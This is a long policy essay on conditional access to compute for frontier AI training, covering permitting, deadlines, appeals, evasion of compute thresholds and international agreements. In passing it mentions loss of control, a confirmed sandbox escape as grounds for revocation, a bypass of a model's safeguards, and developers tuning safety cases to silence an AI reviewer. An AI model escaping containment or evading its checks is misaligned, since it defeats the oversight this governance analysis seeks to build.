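The agency could not act on its own view of the risk. This would protect developers from a hostile official but leave the agency unable to act if a competent evaluator missed something that the agency's own scientists later found. An unconvincing safety case is not on the list either. A permitting body has to be able to refuse compute because a claim lacks support, even if nobody has shown it to be false.

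A draft bill that Anthropic reportedly gave to lawmakers in October was narrower still. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), it limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, and critics said it would let companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. The figure of 50 people in the article's headline matches existing California law. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The word "imminent" seems a bigger problem than the threshold, since any definition of catastrophe needs one. A training gate is meant to act before a model is complete, and harm from a model still three weeks from completion is hardly ever imminent.

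The fairest division of the burden of proof probably depends on whether the developer is requesting access or already has it. A developer requesting a new tranche should have to prove its case, and the permitting body should only have to identify in writing which claim lacks support. If the body wants to revoke access it has already granted, it should be able to stop the run immediately but should then have to justify the decision within days.

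### What happens when time runs out

If a reviewer misses a deadline, the law can let the developer go ahead or make it wait. American merger law mostly lets companies go ahead. Companies planning a large merger notify the government, usually wait 30 days, and may then complete the deal unless officials ask for more information or go to court. That default is tolerable for mergers because a court can break up the merged company later, but a court can't make a model's stolen weights secret again.

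With automatic approval, a gate is only as strong as the reviewer's staffing. Suppose a permitting body has three teams, each of which needs eight weeks to review a run, and the law sets a 60-day deadline. Five developers apply in the same week. The teams finish three reviews on day 56 and have four days left for the other two, so two of the five runs go ahead almost untested. If the law requires explicit approval, those two developers wait until day 112, which is 52 days past the deadline. If each has a million chips and finds other work for 90 percent of them, the extra delay costs each one:

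100,000 chips × 24 hours × 52 days × $2 ≈ $250 million

Both defaults also create bad incentives. Automatic approval gives developers a reason to lobby for a small regulator and to submit their applications together. Explicit approval lets a timid or underfunded regulator halt the whole industry by doing nothing. For frontier training, explicit approval is still the better default, but only if it comes with a remedy for delay. An unjustified delay costs a lot of money, but that is less serious than the irreversible harm an unjustified approval could cause.

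The FDA's handling of finished drugs suggests a way to set deadlines without making approval automatic when they are missed. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund extra reviewers, and in return the agency commits to target dates for most decisions. If it misses a date, the company does not get automatic approval. A permitting body could adopt the same arrangement and refund the fee when it is late. It could also let the developer ask a court to order a decision, but not an approval.

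Even targets like these can affect a reviewer's judgement. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before an FDA deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. After the FDA disputed their data, the researchers published corrected figures that supported the same conclusion. The permitting body should therefore be able to extend a deadline for a stated reason, such as a test result far above the forecast.

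Another default in American law could defeat the scheme. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, if the holder of a federal licence for a continuing activity applies in time for a renewal or a new licence, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides. This keeps a radio station from going off the air because of a backlog, but it might also let a developer continue a training run past a hold point just by applying for the next tranche on time. A permit for a fixed number of FLOP may avoid the problem, since the developer uses it up, but Congress should remove the doubt by explicitly exempting tranches from the rule.

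### Whether AI can help with the review

AI tools could shorten the queue if their judgement were good enough. The TASTE test gives some evidence on this, though it concerns research proposals, not safety cases. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose one AI safety research proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. Random guessing would get 46 pairs right on average, give or take about five, so the best model's score of about 55 is only modest evidence of skill.

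In November, Sarah Wang reported a rerun with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to chance and one scored below it. Models had improved a great deal at mathematics and programming by then, so a regulator can't assume that a more capable model will also judge safety arguments better.

The human figure is not very high either, which is a reason to use several reviewers. If three people are each right 77 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 87 percent of the time:

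0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 ≈ 0.87

Three copies of one model would gain much less, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

AI can still save reviewers time on work they can check. It can compare the meter's record with the permit, find claims with no evidence attached, and list every change since the last hold point. It could also propose defeaters. AI should be able to raise objections but not approve anything, because a reviewer can dismiss a poor objection in a few minutes, while a mistaken approval could release 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The body should use models from more than one company and not tell applicants which ones, because a developer could otherwise revise its safety case until the reviewing model stopped objecting.

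### Appeals

A developer needs a way to challenge a refusal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan senators discussed in September would have let the developer go to federal court. Anthropic's framework offers legislators a stronger protection for developers, which would require the agency to sue to get any remedy. In an emergency, the agency could impose a provisional order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

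The most important rule is whether training may continue during an appeal. If it continues during a 30-day appeal, the developer can finish the 17-day third tranche before the court rules. If it stops and the developer wins, the lost month would cost the developer about $144 million with 90 percent of its chips doing other work, or $1.4 billion with all of them idle. That is a heavy loss, but the developer can resume from its checkpoint. The hold should therefore stay in place during the appeal, and the law should keep the appeal short.

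A panel of technical experts from outside the permitting body could hear the first appeal within five days. A developer that lost could then go to court, where judges would ask whether the body had followed its own rules and had evidence for its decision. Neither stage would work with a secret standard like the one under Executive Order 14409, because a company cannot properly contest a threshold it is not allowed to read. Where secrecy is unavoidable, the law should let the developer's security-cleared lawyers and engineers see the material.

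Appeals can also bias a regulator towards approval if only developers can bring them, because officials learn that only refusals lead to court cases. In American nuclear licensing, people whose interests a reactor may affect can request a hearing too. A permitting scheme could similarly let the outside testers appeal when the regulator approves a run despite their findings.

### How far courts would allow licensing

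In the United States, developers might argue that requiring a licence to train or publish a model restricts free speech. The leading case on licensing speech is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system. The Court held that the censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof, that any restraint before a ruling must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly. If these requirements applied to model licences, the permitting body would carry the burden of proof.

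Courts have not settled whether free-speech protections apply to AI models. In 1999, a US federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licensing of it was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. A condition on a data centre's security or shutdown system looks much safer legally than one on what a model may output. Rules on compute also regulate machines more than ideas. A ban on publishing model weights would probably face the hardest legal challenge.

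Congress can also override state laws. A draft House bill in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). President Trump had already issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025. State Senator Josh Becker, now SB 27's author, condemned that order in his office's *California State Senator Becker ‘Slams’ President Trump’s Executive Order* (2025).

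Opinion in Congress seems to have shifted since then. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of SAFE, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A developer that already has to satisfy California would still prefer a single national standard, so the argument will probably return as soon as a federal bill looks likely to pass.

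### What a regulator can take back

Export controls can quickly take a model out of use. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce imposed them on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, by Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. The department lifted the controls later that month, and Anthropic restored access.

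This was possible because the models ran on computers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled. A permitting body could also stop a training run, withhold the next tranche, or order the developer to lock away a checkpoint. It could not recall weights that had been published or stolen. It could forbid further use of a dataset but could not retrieve the copies. The Commission's power to recall a model has the same limit once people have downloaded it. The body should therefore demand the most evidence before approving steps that it cannot undo, and a permit to train should never include permission to publish the weights.

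A power to revoke also needs a penalty that a rich company will respect. The bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. Suppose that such an order covered training, and that a developer ignored one at the second hold point of the million-chip run. By the time it finished the remaining 17.4 days, it would owe:

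17.4 × $20 million ≈ $350 million

That is about a quarter of what the run costs, and a company that expected to gain billions from being first might pay it. SB 27's fines could be larger, at up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day. The bill does not yet state the percentage, but at 0.1 percent, a company with $50 billion in revenue would owe up to $50 million a day for each violation. It is safer to cut off the compute directly, through the cloud company or whoever controls the machines, and keep fines for punishing the attempt.

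American law generally requires an agency to give notice and a chance to comply before it revokes a licence, except in cases of wilful breach or threats to public health or safety. A statute should specify which events qualify for these exceptions, such as a confirmed escape from the sandbox.

### Keeping politics out of the decision

The power to withhold compute would let officials reward or punish some of the world's most valuable companies. An administration could delay a permit for a developer that had criticised it, or demand political favours in return for one. It could also approve an ally's unsafe training run, which might be more dangerous and would attract fewer complaints because the developer would have no reason to object.

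Informal control makes this kind of abuse easier. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's approval requirement in effect formalises the Trump administration's current approach, although the executive order is voluntary on paper. A company that depends on officials' goodwill has no published test to pass and no formal refusal to appeal. The public account of the June export controls shows no political motive, but officials cut off every user's access to two leading models and restored it within weeks, and no court ruled on either decision.

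Amodei asked in June for protection against political favouritism, and Anthropic's framework suggests holding all models of equivalent capability to the same standard. That would work better if the permitting body had to publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals, so that outsiders could compare how it treated different companies. The body should also record any contact with ministers or White House staff about a pending application. Fixed terms for its leaders would help, though less in the United States, where the Supreme Court has been widening the president's power to dismiss agency heads.

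Rules that remove all discretion could leave out some dangers, because nobody can yet list every way in which a model might be dangerous. Anthropic's four violations leave too little discretion. A better limit would let the body refuse for any reason connected with the safety case, as long as it gave the reason in writing and a panel could overrule it within days.

### The charge of regulatory capture

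Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors or avoid stricter rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Mowshowitz expects opponents to say the same about the California bills, and answers that the bills' main restrictions apply only to frontier developers, so they would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worse off.

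That answer holds for SB 27 because of its $1 billion spending threshold, but it would be weaker for a scheme that covered every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The four teams of testers described earlier would work about 408 person-weeks on each run, which costs roughly $4.6 million at $500,000 per tester a year. That would add 0.3 percent to the cost of a 10²⁷ FLOP run priced at $1.4 billion, but a third to the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, which would be $14 million at the same price per FLOP. A permitting body could avoid favouring large companies by charging fees in proportion to compute and sending smaller teams to smaller runs.

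Leading developers can also benefit from regulatory capture without excluding anyone. Anthropic has offered lawmakers a draft that would let the government act only in extreme cases, and OpenAI wants a say in what counts as adequate safeguards. Weak rules would benefit every developer and harm the public, so exempting small companies does not address this problem. Legislators still need developers' technical advice, but they should publish the drafts that companies give them and ask independent testers to identify any clauses that would have stopped a regulator from responding to the attack on Hugging Face.

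## How the conditions can be evaded and what they cost

Even with every legal power it needs, a permitting body controls only the training runs that developers submit to it. A developer might need less compute than the threshold, use compute in ways the threshold doesn't count, or win approval with a weak safety case. It might also train abroad, copy someone else's model, or download one for free. Closing these gaps takes money and time, and some of that burden falls on people who pose little danger.

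### Needing less compute

Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a reduction of about threefold a year from the falling price of running open models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the requirement halved every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. At threefold a year, what once took 10²⁶ FLOP would three years later take:

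10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is well below the European threshold of 10²⁵, and threefold may be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, including training after pretraining, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its headline figure by giving some capability levels more weight than others, which is a matter of judgement. The institute campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI.

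| Yearly reduction | Compute needed after three years for what took 10²⁶ FLOP | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $17 million |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $5 million |
| Tenfold | 10²³ | $140,000 |
| Fiftyfold | 8 × 10²⁰ | $1,100 |

The last row is hard to believe because it assumes that developers keep up an extreme rate for three years. But the estimates are uncertain, and Epoch AI warns that many of them come from trend lines fitted to a handful of models.

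A fixed threshold therefore gives society only a limited time to prepare. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and permits are required for runs above 10²⁵. Developers would need a hundredfold gain in efficiency to reproduce that ability without a permit. This would take about four years if efficiency triples each year, or two years if it grows tenfold each year. Governments would have that long to fix vulnerable software or prepare vaccines.

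Recent data from OpenAI suggest that the head start could be shrinking. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, tested on OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

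That does not mean thresholds now decay seven times as fast, because extra compute also lowers loss. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, attributes the jump to OpenAI applying two years of research at once, with spare compute, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. If so, the jump may not repeat. METR noted on 5 December that two indices of models' capabilities show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). This evidence is too weak to justify resetting a threshold, but a regulator that planned to review its threshold every three years should probably review it every year.

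Withholding compute may also slow the efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to a new type of network, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. Both help large runs far more than small ones, so a developer with little compute would get much less out of such changes. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and test the biggest past advances.

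This evidence is encouraging but limited. *On the Origin* extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

### Using compute that the gate does not count

The crudest way to evade a compute threshold is to split a training run. A developer trains to just under the threshold, declares the model finished, and counts further training from the same weights as a new run. It could also have a large model write the training text for a small one. A threshold should therefore count all the compute that went into the starting weights and into any training text that another model generated.

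Splitting a training run between sites is harder to detect. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) describes training spread over many small clusters, each within the limit for a single cluster. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring starts, or ask internet providers to look for the traffic this training produces. Barnett thinks a competent developer might be able to hide that traffic.

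Developers can also shift compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. This is the main weakness of a proposal to use pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), makes in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki wants "common limits" that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning.

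*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which models learn to act on computers. Labs also calculate loss differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) observes that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Measuring loss per character would correct for this difference, but developers could still use reinforcement learning to raise capability without lowering pretraining loss.

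A threshold on total training compute covers reinforcement learning, but not the compute a developer uses to run a finished model for longer or to run more copies of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute for running models. Barnett's partial answer is that a model that becomes dangerous only with a great deal of running time needs a large cluster, which inspectors may already be watching.

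Audited accounts of all a company's compute would help against most of these tricks. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI research fails if the developer has compute that nobody monitors. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log and classify every job and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their example, a developer uses 64 percent of its compute to make models more capable and 19 percent to serve customers.

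An auditor could compare the logged chip-hours with the number of chips the company owns or rents, and ask about any shortfall. Classification is the weak point, because safety research often also makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean would count all such work as capability research, which is strict but gives developers less room to relabel capability work as safety work.

### Passing the gate with a weak safety case

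A developer can meet the conditions with a bad safety case if the permitting body can't recognise one. This is the main objection to schemes like conditional release in Westover (2026), *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also for the AI Futures Project. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue, so Westover expects them to approve dangerous models and also give the companies a "stamp of approval".

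Westover also argues that a check before deployment comes too late, doesn't address the theft of methods and models, and gives developers a reason to avoid risky tests. Westover adds that vague standards would let regulators favour one company over another, and that the scheme might stop development for so long that an adversary gets ahead.

Some of these objections apply less to conditional access to compute and data than to the schemes Westover describes, which block deployment, because a gate before pretraining acts earlier and can refuse a developer whose security is poor. But the central objection still applies. Safety claims made before training are narrower and easier to defend, but they depend on containment that a much more capable model might defeat. If the permitting body could not judge the safety case for such a model, it would have to refuse permission, and Westover doubts that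 it would do so.

Westover would rather limit AI research directly while researchers build a proper science of risk assessment. One such limit would ban developers from using models less than six months old for AI research. Under SB 27, legislators could combine direct limits with safety cases by letting a convincing safety case raise a developer's cap on research compute. If regulators proved to be poor judges of safety cases, they could refuse every increase and the original cap would still work.

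### Training somewhere else

Chips reach developers outside the scheme in three ways: through foreign data centres, through smuggling, and from factories that the controlling countries do not supply. Smuggling is the hardest to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. If one developer had all 140,000 in one place and each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a month of training would come to:

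140,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Smugglers sell to many buyers, so no single developer is likely to have had that much, but the total is too large to ignore. Barnett adds that smuggled chips often have no formal records, so investigators cannot find them through the accounts and shipping papers used to trace other chips.

China also makes its own AI chips, which American permits don't cover. A senior American export official told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 that year. That was more than a year ago, and production may have grown since.

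The best countermeasure is to track chips from the factory. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because so few plants make them. It also helps that most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. A government can discourage developers from moving abroad by applying its conditions to any model sold in its market, as the European Union does with its disclosure duties, but this doesn't cover models that are never sold.

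How much this matters depends on how close the competition is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, another MIRI proposal, that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and worse methods to steal.

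### Copying and downloading

Copying usually means distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute. A developer who did as well today could reproduce most of the capabilities of a 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Reuters reported in November that one unnamed American official said Washington mainly attributed the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI to distillation,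 while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

If distillation explains most of the catching up, conditional release in the United States also slows the followers, and the six-month estimate is too pessimistic. If it explains only a small part, each delay gives rivals time to catch up. Westover thinks that much Chinese progress depends on American progress, but nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question.

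Developers can make distillation harder by verifying heavy users, limiting their requests and hiding the reasoning a model writes before it answers. These measures inconvenience honest customers, and a patient person copying the model can still spread requests over many accounts. Keeping the model inside the company works better, but a training permit doesn't require that.

Anyone can download open-weight models. Two of the best known, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to the estimates Scher and colleagues use. Both figures are below the European threshold. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive, and that a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train.

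A permitting body cannot undo the release of an open model, but it should test applicants' models against the best open ones. If an open model can already help with a dangerous task, refusing compute to a developer whose model would be no better at that task adds very little safety.

### What compliance costs, and who can pay

No developer has yet had to satisfy a scheme like this, so nobody knows what a safety case for a training run would cost. If ten staff spent six months writing one, at the $500,000 a year each assumed earlier for testers, it would cost $2.5 million. Four teams of outside testers would add about $4.6 million, for a total of about $7.1 million.

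| Size of run | Cost of the run | Case and testing as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | About half |
| 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $5 million | 140% |
| 10²³ FLOP | $140,000 | About 50 times the cost |

This sum is trivial for the largest developers, but it would be much harder for a young company planning its first large run to pay. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for a single quarter of 2026.

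The problem gets worse as training becomes more efficient, because a regulator has to lower the compute threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, and every reduction brings in developers who are less able to pay. A threshold of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cover academics too, since Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer could complete a run of that size in about 20 days if it had no other users. To keep up with efficiency gains and still protect small developers, a regulator would need a much cheaper procedure for small runs.

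Shared facilities are probably the best way to make safety cases cheaper. Claims about containment, theft of weights and shutdown depend mostly on the building and its staff, so a cloud company could write that part of the case once, pay to have it tested and let every tenant rely on it. A university group would then have to make the case only for its own model.

It is less clear than the table suggests whether the scheme would entrench the leading companies. They can easily afford the paperwork, and they trained their current models before any conditions existed. An entrant would have to wait behind them for a small number of testers. But a follower seeks permission for abilities that testers have already studied in another company's model, while the leader has to make a safety case for abilities that nobody has seen. Strict conditions could therefore narrow the gap. Some people would welcome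 that. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence includes spreading power across more companies and countries.

### What one developer's restraint buys

Delaying a single training run may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The main reason the effect is small is that the company's other research continues, with staff and AI agents improving the methods the run will use while it waits.

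| Measure | Median delay in the AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
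| A 15 percent cap on compute for capability research from January 2027 | About a year until rapid AI self-improvement |

These figures come from one group's model of a process that has not happened yet, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. The last estimate is from Larsen and Dean, who call it rough. But the ranking is plausible, and it implies that five-day holds in a training run would hardly slow AI. Designers should therefore justify the holds by what testers learn during them. Anyone who wants delay for its own sake needs to limit research compute as well.

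Stopping may have benefits beyond the direct delay. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional version in which one leading company stops its frontier training on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts again if nobody follows. Irving thinks this is in some ways easier than a mutual promise to pause, because such a promise obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions. Westover similarly argues that a company that gives something up now is easier to believe than one that promises to stop when things become dangerous. So far there is no sign that Anthropic's delay has led a competitor to match it.

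### Who gives up the compute

A scheme that moves compute into safety work has to take it from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economist's model of a single lab to examine whether that compute should come from serving customers or from capability research. In the starting scenario, the lab puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 45 percent into serving customers and 5 percent into safety. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms the top experts, with a 75 percent chance of losing control on the way.

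Progress in the model depends on the square root of research compute:

speed of research ∝ √(compute for research)

If the lab halves its research compute, research runs at about 71 percent of its former speed. The slower pace gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new capability arrives, but it also gives existing models more months in which they could do harm. If the lab takes the compute from customers instead, new capabilities arrive on the same dates and customers get somewhat less service.

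The choice depends on how much compute customers would get once capability research is finished, when the lab could turn those chips over to them. If customers end up with more than 63.5 percent of all compute, they gain a lot from finishing, and they lose less by giving up service now than by waiting longer. If they end up with less, capability research should contribute too. Gan adds that taking compute from research would sacrifice less in either case, based on one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, where at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers.

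In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent if customers make a limited sacrifice, worth about two months of their service, and safety work is done as early as possible. If the starting risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Gan makes clear that these are scenario results, not forecasts, and that the risk levels are judgements used as inputs. The model also includes only one lab, represents its rivals with a 12-month limit on delay, and assumes that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research.

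When a permitting body refuses a tranche, the permit could reserve a share of the chips for fixing whatever the testers found, rather than leaving them idle or giving them all to customers. That share could be larger early on, when the resulting knowledge can protect everything that follows.

### What an international version would need

Countries would have to agree on a threshold, find a way to check one another, and have a reason to join. The main proposals differ on all three:

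| Proposal | Limit on training | How countries or companies check | Reason to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10²² | Inspectors at the chips; no more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites | Assurance that rivals have stopped; security; access to AI for permitted uses; sanctions on those who refuse |
| Belfield | Each country regulates its own frontier runs | An international agency certifies the national rules | Access to advanced chips |
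| AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* | Slower research, with superintelligence delayed to 2040 | More transparency from developers | Power spread across more companies and countries |
| Pachocki | Common limits based on loss and other measures | Comparable figures from each developer | Every developer faces the same limit |

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead the agreement. Their ban on training runs starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the 10²⁷ FLOP run described earlier, so it would have stopped DeepSeek-R1. They also want to restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let developers train more capable models without crossing the threshold. That makes their plan more consistent than one that limits only compute, but also far more intrusive, since inspectors would have to track what researchers are working on.

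The 16-chip limit shows how small a cluster the checks must be able to detect. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred hidden clusters of that size, containing about $50 million of chips in total, could do it in 18 days if their owner could link them without losing speed. Today's methods would lose a good deal of speed, but research on distributed training aims to reduce that loss.

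Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The more technical objection is that nobody could check compliance in time. Tamper-resistant on-chip checks are still in development, governments may refuse to open military data centres, and it is nearly impossible to verify that a model has been deleted. According to Barnett, several of the changes that would defeat an agreement are almost impossible to reverse, including algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model.

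Cruder checks are available now. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could switch off or disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would cut off everyone who uses the AI running on them, so it suits a short emergency better than a lasting agreement. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous access to the machines until on-chip methods are ready.

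An international form of conditional release would be harder to verify than a halt, under which any large training run is a violation. With conditional release, inspectors would have to tell an approved run from a forbidden one on the same chips without learning the developer's secrets, and each country would have to trust the safety cases that the others accepted. Supporters of a halt doubt that this trust could be justified, because they think no regulator or international body yet knows how to align a highly advanced model.

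Lifland still thinks an agreement is necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed, Lifland would resume research as slowly as competition allowed. Amodei rejects a pause, partly for fear that authoritarian states would get ahead. Both positions depend on an accurate count of who has how many chips, which will get harder to make as the chips spread.
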